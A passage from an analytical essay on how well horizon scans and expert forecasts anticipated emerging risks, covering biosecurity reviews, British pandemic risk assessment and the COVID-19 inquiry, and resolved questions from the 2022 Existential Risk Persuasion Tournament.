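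The looser standard is often the relevant one for someone running a horizon scan. A scan that named microplastics in 2009 was useful even though it gave no date or quantity, but it would have failed under a rule that required both. With the looser standard, though, graders can end up accepting almost any later development as a match. Karnofsky was asking whether long-range thinking is worth doing at all, and a rough match may be enough to answer that. Luu wanted to know whether readers should believe specific claims, and for that question a low score on such claims is hard to dismiss.

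Luu thought the better predictors did well because they knew their fields in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew only superficially and seldom examined their past errors. This explanation is plausible, but Luu based it on a handful of people, some of them chosen because they had been right. Wise compared half a century of predictions and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject.

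## Biosecurity reviews and what followed them

Governments rely heavily on panels of specialists to tell them how biology might be misused, which is a problem if technical expertise adds as little to forecasting accuracy as Wise found. Six published reviews of emerging biological risk are now old enough to compare with later events. The US National Academies produced three of them (2004, 2006 and 2018), groups led from Cambridge ran the bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020, and the World Health Organization (WHO) organised a scan in 2021. Few of them contain a dated prediction, so a reader can judge whether the panels focused on the right topics but can seldom score their accuracy.

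Most of the reviews deal with "dual-use" research, which can serve good or harmful ends. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge gives the WHO's definition of the worrying kind as life science research "intended for benefit but which might be misapplied to do harm". For example, a study of how a disease spreads may help health officials contain it but may also interest someone who wants to spread it. Export law uses the term more broadly. *Dual-use research of concern guidelines* (Sett, 2024) notes that European Union rules apply it to any item with both civil and military uses, which can include an email.

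### Three reviews by the National Academies

The National Academies are private institutions that advise the US government on science through expert committees. Their report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* came out in October 2003, two years after the September 11 attacks, and as a book in 2004. It is often called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee examined American rules on biological research and concluded that they protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidents but did not address deliberate misuse. No national or international body had the authority to decide, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

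The committee named seven classes of experiment that scientists should submit for review. It kept to work that was already feasible or soon would be, tried to avoid improbable scenarios, and called it "imprudent" to look too far ahead. It expected that others would have to widen the list over time. Judging the seven classes as a forecast would be unfair because they were a filter for research proposals.

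The National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) was required to look five to ten years ahead. The committee, co-chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, declined to give a ranked list of future threats because research was moving so fast that any list would stay useful for "months, not years". It instead sorted technologies into four groups by purpose, such as designing particular molecules or understanding whole biological systems. The groups are so broad that almost any later advance fits into one of them.

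The 2006 review cited a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, that terrorists would probably carry out a major biological attack by 2020. No such attack took place. One failed forecast doesn't show that the Council's forecasters were badly calibrated, because likely events sometimes don't happen. But the forecast is one of the few statements in any of the six reviews precise enough to check against events.

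The other statement was the committee's recommendation that the government encourage "flexible, agile, and generic technology platforms" for making vaccines quickly against unanticipated threats. Fourteen years later, vaccine developers used platforms of this kind to respond to COVID-19. The committee had correctly identified the need for them, though it had not predicted when they would be ready or which disease would require them.

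The US Department of Defense requested the third review, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. At a public briefing described in *NASEM Report* (Denton, 2018), the committee's chair, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, and four other members presented their framework for deciding how much concern a new capability deserves. The framework has four factors: how easy the technology is to use, how hard it would be to produce an effective weapon, what expertise and resources an attacker would need, and how far countermeasures could limit the damage.

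The committee used these factors to rank capabilities by relative concern. The ranking is more useful to an official with a limited budget than four broad groups of technologies. However, it included no dates or probabilities, so nothing that happened by 2026 could show that it was right or wrong. Even an attack using a low-ranked capability would be compatible with it, because a low rank does not mean that such an attack is impossible.

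### The 2017 scan and its organisers' look back

The claims in the bioengineering scans are more specific, because the organisers sorted each issue by when it might become relevant. For the 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues recruited 27 people in Britain and the United States with backgrounds in research, industry, security and policy. The panel's main themes were biology's growing dependence on digital information, unequal access to new technology, and public trust.

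When Kemp and colleagues published the next scan in 2020, they identified four issues from the earlier list that had developed. One was human genome editing, which the 2017 panel had placed within five years. In November 2018 (Kemp and colleagues misdate this to late 2019), the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from edited embryos. This was germline editing, meaning the girls could pass the changes on to their own children. The panel had raised this question a year before, but it was no longer a faint signal by then. As the 2017 summary mentioned, scientists had already repaired disease-causing mutations in human embryos in the laboratory.

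The 2017 panel's warning about pandemic vaccine platforms was more valuable, but its timing was much less accurate. The panel put "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics" in its most distant group, more than ten years away. Britain authorised the first of the new COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, three years after the scan came out. The panel's examples were standardised components for influenza vaccines and antibodies grown in plants. Its summary did not mention messenger RNA, the technology behind that first vaccine. A funder who read the list would have learned that platforms mattered, but might have funded them last and chosen the wrong ones.

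The evidence for the other two issues is thinner. On improved photosynthesis, Kemp and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which engineered plants produced about 20 per cent more biomass in the field. The 2017 panel had hoped for larger harvests of food crops, and more biomass does not always mean more grain. On military funding, the 2017 panel had written of "accelerating" research by defence agencies. Kemp and colleagues report that funding "remained substantial" and name two American programmes, one on tissue repair and one on skin that repels mosquitoes. They give no figures showing whether spending rose.

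The precision of the 2017 list can't be calculated from these four successes, because the review did not systematically check the other 16 of its 20 issues. When the journal's referees asked whether any of the 2017 issues had come into effect, Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive analysis would need its own method and article, and that they had only highlighted some issues that seemed to have become more prominent.

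At least one of the 16 has since had a clear outcome. The 2017 panel expected disputes, in five to ten years, over whether countries should share in the profits when companies use genetic sequences that originated in their wildlife. In December 2022 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed to set up a system for sharing these benefits, and a fund for the payments opened in 2025. The panel got the subject and the timing right. It again had little lead over specialists, because the parties had already discussed the question in December 2016.

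### The 2020 list

Kemp and colleagues found seven themes across their 20 issues: funding and politics, regulation, climate change, the move from laboratory to field, inequality, the convergence of technologies, and misuse. Only one of the 20 titles refers to malicious use, and the list is mostly about medicine, farming and governance rather than biological threats.

By 2026 the forecast period had ended for only five issues, the ones the panel expected to matter within five years. They were the outsourcing of laboratory work, crops for a changing climate, the influence of philanthropists on research, the regulation of DNA databases, and the design of proteins for chosen functions. Several were already under way in 2020. Kemp and colleagues themselves described drought-tolerant crops on sale and police searches of a consumer DNA database, so the continued importance of these subjects is weak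 evidence of foresight.

Protein design is the most impressive of the five. The panel expected machine learning, in which software learns from patterns in data, to help bring about a "potential revolution" in designing proteins, with medical and industrial benefits and some risk of misuse. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers in protein design and structure prediction.

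This forecast might still not count as a success if success means reliable design on demand rather than rapid progress. The CNTR Monitor, an arms-control publication, said in 2024 that scientists could not yet design proteins and other biological systems to specific requirements, though that assessment seems too sweeping. The panel also had a fairly strong signal when it met in October 2019, because the first version of AlphaFold had won the field's main protein structure prediction contest ten months earlier.

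The panel was too cautious about organs from gene-edited pigs, which it placed more than ten years away. American surgeons transplanted a pig heart into a living patient in January 2022 and a pig kidney in March 2024. Routine use is still some way off, so the panel's date may yet prove right if that is what it meant by relevance. Wintle and colleagues admitted in 2017 that relevance is a "subjective and fuzzy measure", which could refer to the start of a development, its establishment or a tipping point.

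### No entry for language models

Besides the use of AI in protein design, the panel behind the 2020 scan listed the use of machine learning and other computing technologies on human genetic data, and it named AI as one of the neighbouring fields that would shape bioengineering. But it had no entry for general-purpose large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can read, write and reason in language. The scan came out on 29 May 2020, the day after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an early and influential model of this kind.

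AI soon became a regular subject in biosecurity. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning in the glossary of *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (2023). The Tony Blair Institute warns in *A New National Purpose* that advances in AI "could enable the proliferation of biological weapons". The 2020 list omitted AI, so someone who relied on it to learn what biosecurity specialists would be discussing five years later would have missed one of their main subjects.

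Someone on the panel may still have thought of language models. The organisers published the scores of every proposed issue, so a researcher could look for related proposals that the panel dropped. The rules also made such an entry less likely, because the organisers asked for issues in bioengineering, and a general-purpose writing and reasoning system is not obviously one. In 2017 the participants had voted to remove brain–machine interfaces from the final list because they fell outside the subject. A proposal called "artificial intelligence" would also have been too broad for either scan.

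One omission also isn't enough to estimate the panel's overall recall, because nobody has listed the developments that became important in bioengineering after 2020. People notice the absence of language models because they know what came next. To show that the panel did badly, someone would also have to check whether comparable specialists were already warning about these models in 2019. If hardly any were, the omission reflects how difficult the forecast was.

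The omission is harder to excuse, however, because the panel behind the 2017 list had expected AI software, within five to ten years, to design and analyse experiments and instruct technicians or robots to carry them out. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University reported that a similar system, built on a language model, had planned and run chemical reactions on automated equipment. The 2020 list has no equivalent entry, perhaps because half the participants were new or because the idea no longer seemed novel. Anyone who relied only on that update would have missed the 2017 list's most relevant warning about AI.

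### The World Health Organization's scan

Luke Kemp, lead author of the 2020 scan, also prepared the WHO's *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns* (2021). According to CSER, experts from a range of disciplines considered developments that could cause concern over the next two decades and chose 15 priorities. Unlike the bioengineering scans, this one was specifically about potential harm.

In Sett's summary, the experts expected cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet, to raise concerns within five years, and computational methods including deep learning (the type of machine learning behind language models) to pose higher risks in about ten. AI was therefore on the list a year after the bioengineering panel had given it only a supporting role. The ten-year estimate looks late. The WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* records that in September 2025,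 four years into that period, a WHO meeting with scientific publishers and editors discussed AI as a challenge for overseeing dual-use research. The experts may have been predicting actual harm, though, rather than discussion of the risk.

These lists have much in common. For example, the 2017 panel discussed the security of cloud laboratories, the 2020 panel listed the outsourcing of research to them, and the WHO's experts named them in 2021.

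### Why these reviews are hard to grade

This record is weaker evidence than the 2009 conservation scan, even with that scan's faults. Sutherland and colleagues graded every topic on their list, whereas the only published retrospective on the bioengineering scans is a paragraph by people who helped write the lists, and it covers the topics that had grown.

Predictions about broad themes also rarely turn out wrong. Philanthropists will continue to influence research, and regulators will continue to struggle with DNA databases, whatever happens in the laboratory. Some warnings allow for opposite outcomes. Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny* quotes the WHO scan's expectation that new funding for pandemic research "may facilitate" better countermeasures but also more dangerous discoveries. This is sensible advice to a funder, who should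 prepare for both, but almost nothing that happened in the following five years could have proved it wrong as a prediction.

Themes also recur across reviews, which makes the panels look more far-sighted than they were. In 2006 the National Academies committee urged officials not to rely on fixed lists of dangerous organisms. The 2017 panel presented the weaknesses of such lists as an emerging issue more than ten years away, though it acknowledged a "long-running" debate about them. The 2006 review and both bioengineering scans include growing vaccines in plants. *Trouble on the horizon* reports the same pattern in scans of invasive species, where most of the supposedly emerging issues were already well known to researchers.

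Agreement among the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because an idea that appears in three lists may have come from the same few people. The two bioengineering panels shared many members, and Kemp then worked on the WHO scan. The reviews also drew on earlier work. The 2006 committee said that its findings "build on and reinforce" those of earlier National Academies reports, including the Fink report.

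Deliberate misuse is rare, so the most serious warnings are the hardest to test. Suppose one panel puts the chance of a major attack at 2 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.2 per cent. The probability of eight years without an attack is 85 per cent (0.98⁸) on the first estimate and 98 per cent (0.998⁸) on the second. Eight years without an attack would therefore do little to show which estimate is better, even though they differ by a factor of ten. A period without attacks may also be the result of precautions that the warnings prompted.

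Part of the record is also secret. The 2020 attack forecast came from an unclassified report, and intelligence agencies may have held more specific or more accurate assessments that remain secret. They may also know of plots that failed. Outsiders therefore can't judge from published reviews how well governments as a whole anticipated biological threats.

A panel may also leave out a threat on purpose. Wintle and colleagues explain that their panel excluded some issues because they were too well known, such as the extreme risks posed by small groups with malicious intent. It excluded others as too improbable or too far off, though Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that such issues can be good subjects for a horizon scan. A grader who counted every absent threat as a miss would penalise the panel for following its own rules.

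### Effects on the rules

People who write these reviews can reply that accuracy was never their main aim. The Fink committee wanted better communication between scientists and the government, and a system of oversight. Wintle and colleagues hoped their list would be a starting point for policy. Judged by these aims, a review succeeds if it leads officials to adopt better rules, even if the danger never materialises.

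The Fink report has the best documented influence. Its committee proposed a national board of scientists and security experts to advise on dual-use research, and in 2005 the US government established one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, the board defined dual-use research of concern and identified seven categories of experiment that deserved particular attention. Sett traces many later codes of conduct for scientists to the Fink committee's list.

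Federal policy followed more slowly. The US government issued a policy on overseeing dual-use research in 2012 and a broader one in 2024 that also covered federally funded scientists abroad. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy, so the rules were still unsettled two decades after the review.

The case for the newer scans is weaker. Wintle and colleagues' examples of scans that guided spending and planning come from Antarctic research and conservation. The WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in 2022, a year after its scan, but CSER's account shows that the WHO was already preparing the framework when the scan appeared. The scan may have shaped the framework's contents, but it can't have been the reason the WHO decided to write it.

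A mistaken warning can change the law as easily as a correct one, so a review's influence does not show that it was accurate. Showing that the rules were worth having would require evidence that they prevented harm without blocking too much useful research. Evidence that they prevented harm is very hard to obtain because attacks are rare.

The Fink committee warned that American oversight would "ultimately afford little protection" unless other countries adopted something similar. Twenty years later, Sett found little or no international consensus on how to deal with dual-use risks. The committee also called for programmes to educate scientists, because awareness of possible misuse varied widely among them. At the WHO's 2025 meeting, publishers and editors were still discussing gaps in awareness, along with differing definitions of dual-use research.

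## Government horizon scanning: what inquiries and audits found

Readers of a published biosecurity review can rarely tell what officials did with it. The staff of a public inquiry can often find out, because they can demand internal documents and question ministers under oath. Britain has an unusually full record of such scrutiny, including a 2012 review of the government's horizon scanning, a parliamentary investigation of the programme that followed, and an inquiry into the country's pandemic preparedness.

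These records help to establish whether anyone in government saw a hazard and, if so, whether anyone used the warning. The remedy depends on which step failed. A government that overlooked a hazard may need broader searches or different specialists, and better software might help it. If officials had the warning and did nothing, they probably won't act on a better scan either.

### How common scanning is now

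Governments do a lot of horizon scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a guide for policymakers, draws on a review of 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that studies innovation, collected 64 openly available technology scans from the same years in its *Scan of scans*. It contributed its results to the OECD guide, so the two totals should not be added together.

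Both totals measure activity, but not how many scans were accurate or how many changed a decision. The OECD analysts acknowledge that early signals are hard to interpret, and they call for robust standards.

There is little evidence about the effects of foresight across the field. The European Union paper *Mutual Learning Exercise Foresight State of Play* warns that what is known about the impact of foresight comes from "self-assessments and qualitative reviews, rather than full scientific evaluations". An evaluation task force set up by the APF, a professional body for futurists, agreed that the field had been slow to study its own work systematically. The OECD (2023) calls the distance between foresight expertise and its use in policy the "impact gap".

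### The Day Review

Britain has tried to close that gap many times. In 2012 Jeremy Heywood, the country's most senior civil servant, asked Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review horizon scanning across government. Chambers (2013), in *New structure to help plan for long term*, quotes Day's finding of "weak integration between departments and with the policy agenda". Day also wrote that ministers and officials were too absorbed in tactical matters to spend time on something that might have no effect for 50 years, if ever.

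Day told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that government had people with the necessary skills, although he had expected a shortage. The problem was that scanners often chose their own subjects, had no particular reader in mind and wrote reports that potential users could not understand. They then threw the reports "over the wall" to policy staff, and nobody followed them up. Day thought the Ministry of Defence's study of global trends was excellent, but most of the rest of government "hadn't the faintest idea it existed".

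Day therefore mainly blamed the way scans were used. He was well placed to judge, having been a policy customer for such work himself. But trained staff can still miss important hazards, and only checking old scans against later events would show how often these scanners missed them.

Such checks are difficult when the teams keep changing, and few scanners can have stayed in their posts long enough to see whether a ten-year forecast came true. The Cabinet Office scrapped its security-oriented scanning team in 2010 and had rebuilt the capability by 2013 (Ross, 2013, *Civil servants have built a telescope*). Officials also disbanded a six-year-old network of futures analysts in 2010 because they considered it unwieldy. A senior academic told Day that governments had tried to revive horizon scanning nine or ten times since about the 1950s and had failed every time.

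### The programme that followed

Heywood accepted Day's recommendations and set up a new programme in the Cabinet Office. He chaired a group of department heads, and Day chaired a second group below it. Working groups of officials scanned five subjects: emerging technologies, emerging economies, resource supply, demographic change and young people's attitudes. They condensed the results into papers of five or six pages.

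Day told the Science and Technology Committee that he would judge the programme by its effect on policy and strategy, and that it would not have succeeded if it had made little difference by the end of 2014. This test was clear, but it did not specify how to trace a policy back to a paper. An MP asked Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, how much work his own scanning centre did. He said it had trained more than 100 officials in 18 months and over 530 people had used its toolkit, but he was not sure this was a useful metric.

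The committee reported in May 2014, and UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014) summarises its criticisms: the new groups consisted entirely of civil servants, ministers provided too little oversight, and the programme had no website of its own. The MPs also thought the government was wasting an outstanding team, the Foresight Unit in the Government Office for Science, by giving it only a marginal role.

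Day had already conceded some of this, telling the MPs that neither senior group had outside members yet and that the programme had so far published nothing. SOIF, an organisation that promotes foresight, made a similar criticism in *Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, arguing that papers written by departments would tend to reflect what departments already thought.

The main risk of excluding outsiders was that the programme would miss emerging developments. Their exclusion may have encouraged officials to use the findings, because officials are more likely to read a paper that their own department helped to write. Day wanted to make the programme valuable to government first and bring in academics and companies later. That order was defensible, but it meant that in the first year the people who set policy were also checking the assumptions behind it.

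The programme did become more open. In December 2014 the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) announced the publication of several first-year papers. The Cabinet Office had also merged its scanning staff with those of the Government Office for Science, which partly addressed the complaint about the Foresight Unit. The MPs' report can't have prompted the merger, however, because the Cabinet Office's *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme Team* (2014) dates it to March, two months before the report.

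### How officials choose a reasonable worst case

Scanning feeds into the national risk assessment, which officials use to plan for emergencies. The Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat produced the first one in 2005. It kept the full assessments secret but published a shorter version from 2008. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, describes how officials assessed the risk of disease in the secret versions, which the inquiry's chair had the power to obtain.

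The officials grouped similar risks instead of trying to list everything that could go wrong. They described each group by one "reasonable worst-case scenario", a demanding but plausible example of what might happen. The scenario had to represent the consequences of the whole group and be likely enough, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. Officials then estimated its likelihood and impact, and planners used the result to decide what the country needed to be able to do.

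The assessments consistently had two scenarios for infectious disease in people: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. Officials based the second scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003.

| Year | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |
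| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |

By June 2023, the official count of deaths involving COVID-19 in Britain had passed 225,000, even with lockdowns and vaccines. That was more than 1,000 times the number in the 2019 scenario for a new disease other than influenza. The scenario for influenza, a different disease, came much closer to the actual scale.

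The likelihood test does not explain why officials left out a coronavirus pandemic. In 2018 they told the new health secretary that an influenza pandemic had a 3 per cent chance of starting in any given year, because there had been three in the 20th century. That is a 14 per cent chance over five years (1 − 0.97⁵). Even if a coronavirus pandemic had seemed only a hundredth as likely, at 0.03 per cent a year, its five-year chance would have been about 0.15 per cent, 30 times the cut-off of 0.005 per cent.

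The other test narrowed the range of scenarios, because officials assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics and saw no need for a second scenario of that size. Hallett also criticises the weight they gave to likelihood and recommends planning for improbable events. That is good advice in general, but choosing a better representative scenario would have mattered more here.

The effect on planning is clearest for contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate people who have met an infected person. The influenza scenario left out the effects of countermeasures on the grounds that they were too hard to predict. The 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* points out that officials never considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and needed contact tracing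 as a first step. Neither scenario prompted planners to ask how Britain would trace the contacts of hundreds of thousands of people.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland copied the choice, so all four governments had the same blind spot. Scottish officials took the British figures and substituted Scotland's population, Wales had no national risk register of its own, and Northern Ireland largely followed London's approach.

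### Whether anyone saw it coming

Hallett concludes that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable. SARS had already spread between people in several countries, and a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had caused a large hospital outbreak in South Korea in 2015. She rejects the argument, made by several government departments and witnesses, that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

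The argument is convincing about the type of hazard but weaker about its size. Health services had recorded only 8,096 cases of SARS and about 2,500 of MERS, so officials could reasonably have concluded that countries could contain such viruses. Experts throughout the Western world also advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett accepts that it still is. But officials could have included a pandemic of unknown cause without predicting a coronavirus. The World Health Organization had encouraged this in 2018 by adding "Disease X" to its list of research priorities.

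Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. She said the British system used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, then relied on adapting them quickly to events. She also said that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her staff did not have the capacity. That would be a strong objection to writing several scenarios for every risk on a national list, but it is less persuasive for pandemics, which officials had ranked as the most serious civil emergency for 14 years.

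### Whether anyone used the warnings

Officials had recognised the danger of an influenza pandemic but had not prepared well even for that. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and Hallett found that ministers virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. She also found that planners had paid little attention to preventing infections, as opposed to coping with the sick and the dead.

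The record for other diseases is worse. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, which would have led readers to think the warning had been acted on. Hallett asked for the plan, received nothing that matched, and is not satisfied that it ever existed. The inquiry obtained two interim plans from health agencies, written in 2003 for SARS and in 2014 for MERS, but these mainly covered the agencies' own work.

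Officials also received warnings about the assessment itself. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the previous year's swine flu pandemic, was concerned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In October 2013 Walport wrote to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised this twice more in 2014 and told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". His successor, Patrick Vallance, warned Hammond in July 2019 that the method did not adequately capture how one risk can set off another. She agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began within months.

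Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018/2019 risk register that the health service might be unable to cope with an emergency because of inadequate planning. Hallett heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about it. A better scan would not have helped, because the department had already identified the problem correctly and in time.

No outsider reviewed the national risk assessment until 2021, when the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using several scenarios for each risk. The 2022 edition has more general pandemic scenarios. In its reply to the inquiry, the UK government said it had brought in more external challenge and set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience. It is easier to confirm that a committee and a new method exist than to confirm that preparation has improved, which only an exercise or another emergency will test.

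### Singapore and the United States

Singapore put its scanners closer to decision-makers. Its Centre for Strategic Futures is in the Prime Minister's Office, and a foresight unit in the finance ministry is responsible for building futures work into the budget. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022) calls the system "extremely successful" and attributes its impact to this closeness. The link with the budget addresses Day's complaint, since a warning that reaches the finance ministry has some chance of leading to funding.

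The praise is based on literature and on interviews with foresight specialists, including at least one from Singapore's own centre. Prítyi and colleagues say that the interviewees are not a representative sample, and they do not report how many warnings officials acted on.

The pandemic is only a rough test of whether foresight units help. Singapore's official death rate from COVID-19 was about a tenth of Britain's, but SARS had killed 33 people in Singapore in 2003, whereas Britain had four cases and no deaths. Singapore's leaders may have prepared because they remembered SARS, with or without a foresight unit. Singapore also had a serious failure in 2020, when the virus spread through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, who made up the great majority of that year's recorded cases.

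In the United States, a good description of a future pandemic achieved little on its own. The National Intelligence Council, whose forecast of a biological attack by 2020 failed, did much better with natural disease. In *Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, it described a pandemic of a new respiratory illness. It considered bird flu a likely cause, named the SARS coronavirus as another candidate, and thought the disease would probably emerge in a crowded area where people live close to animals, such as parts of China or South-East Asia. The Council gave no probability, so nobody can score the passage as a forecast. But American officials had a public warning of the right kind of hazard 11 years before covid-19 emerged, and the disease still killed more than a million people in the country.

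### What inquiries leave out

Most inquiries follow disasters, so they examine an unusual sample of warnings. Suppose officials receive 50 serious warnings in a decade, act sensibly on 40 and neglect ten, and one of the ten becomes a catastrophe. The inquiry will find a neglected warning and a culture that allowed it, but it will not usually examine the 40 warnings that officials handled well.

Hindsight adds to the distortion. Hallett's staff knew which disease they were looking for when they identified more than 18,000 relevant documents, and Walport's letters stand out because a pandemic came. A fair test would also include the equally worried letters about dangers that never appeared, and whether a busy minister could have distinguished them from Walport's.

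Hine's review is a partial exception, since swine flu turned out to be mild. Britain's official death toll was 457, whereas the government's worst case in July 2009 had been 65,000. Investigations like hers can identify the consequences of overreaction, which inquiries into catastrophes seldom find.

The main source on warnings that officials heeded is the government itself. In evidence to MPs in 2013, HM Government listed scans that it considered influential. *Future Flooding* (2004) helped to shape a 20-year flood strategy and the plan for protecting the Thames estuary. A 2006 study of infectious diseases played a "pivotal role" in a £55 million investment in new diagnostic technology, and an interim report on computer trading influenced European financial rules. The list shows that some scans were used, but it can't show how often scans were ignored, because officials selected the examples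 for a committee that was investigating their work.

Using a study's findings did not guarantee results. In 2011 ministers drew on a 2007 study of obesity when they announced the aim of a downward trend in excess weight among children by 2020, but childhood obesity in England was higher in 2020 than in 2011. The 2006 study of infectious diseases led to spending on diagnostic technology, yet in 2020 Britain had no system ready for large-scale testing and tracing.

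### Judging scans by the decisions they improve

Practitioners often object to being judged on predictions. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* tells civil servants that scanning does not aim to predict the future. It gives policy teams material for scenarios, which they can use to check whether a policy would hold up in different circumstances. A scan that had listed a coronavirus pandemic in 2015 would have been worth having even if none had occurred, provided it led someone to ask whether the influenza plan would work for another virus.

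This is a good reason not to count every unrealised hazard as a failure. Scans are no easier to defend, though, because a claim that one improved a decision requires some idea of what officials would have done otherwise. Accuracy also still matters. Officials who prepare for one danger have less money for others, so a list full of remote hazards can make decisions worse.

British pandemic planning did worse by this standard than it would have done on prediction alone. Officials deserve considerable credit for foreseeing a pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but ministers dropped the pandemic strategy the first time it was used, and nobody could produce the SARS plan.

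The Foresight Centre, a think tank at Estonia's parliament, reviews its old work after a certain period and compares its scenarios with what happened. According to Prítyi and colleagues, this helps practitioners show senior decision-makers the value of their work. The reviews also take place without a disaster to prompt them.

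## Expert forecasts of emerging risks that have since been resolved

Few biosecurity panels or government scanners have attached probabilities to their warnings, so their record is hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has run three studies of emerging risks in which participants gave numerical answers to precise questions. Some of those questions have since been resolved, all within about three years. The studies avoid most of the problems that Muehlhauser found in older forecasts, but they test foresight over a much shorter period than many horizon scans cover.

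### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and the other 80 were experts. The organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, to find out whether people who disagreed about these threats could change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run danger from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

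The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The biggest surprises were about AI. Language models scored far higher than most participants expected on three standard tests, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

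| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. But all four results depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who misjudged that would probably get every row wrong, so the four errors are closer to one serious mistake than to four separate ones.

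By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse,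 scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

The participants did less well against two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues", and individually they beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, as Dalkey's work on groups would suggest. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline. Extending a trend also ranked first in Mullins's comparison of older forecasts, so that result now has support from two quite different sets of questions.

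Losing to a forecast of "nothing changes" is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. As the institute points out, many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and average scores barely reward knowledge of rare events. If a disaster has a true chance of 2 per cent, a forecaster who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196, while someone who rules the disaster out has an expected score of 0.0200. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.0004, and the person who ruled the disaster out gets the better score 98 times in 100.

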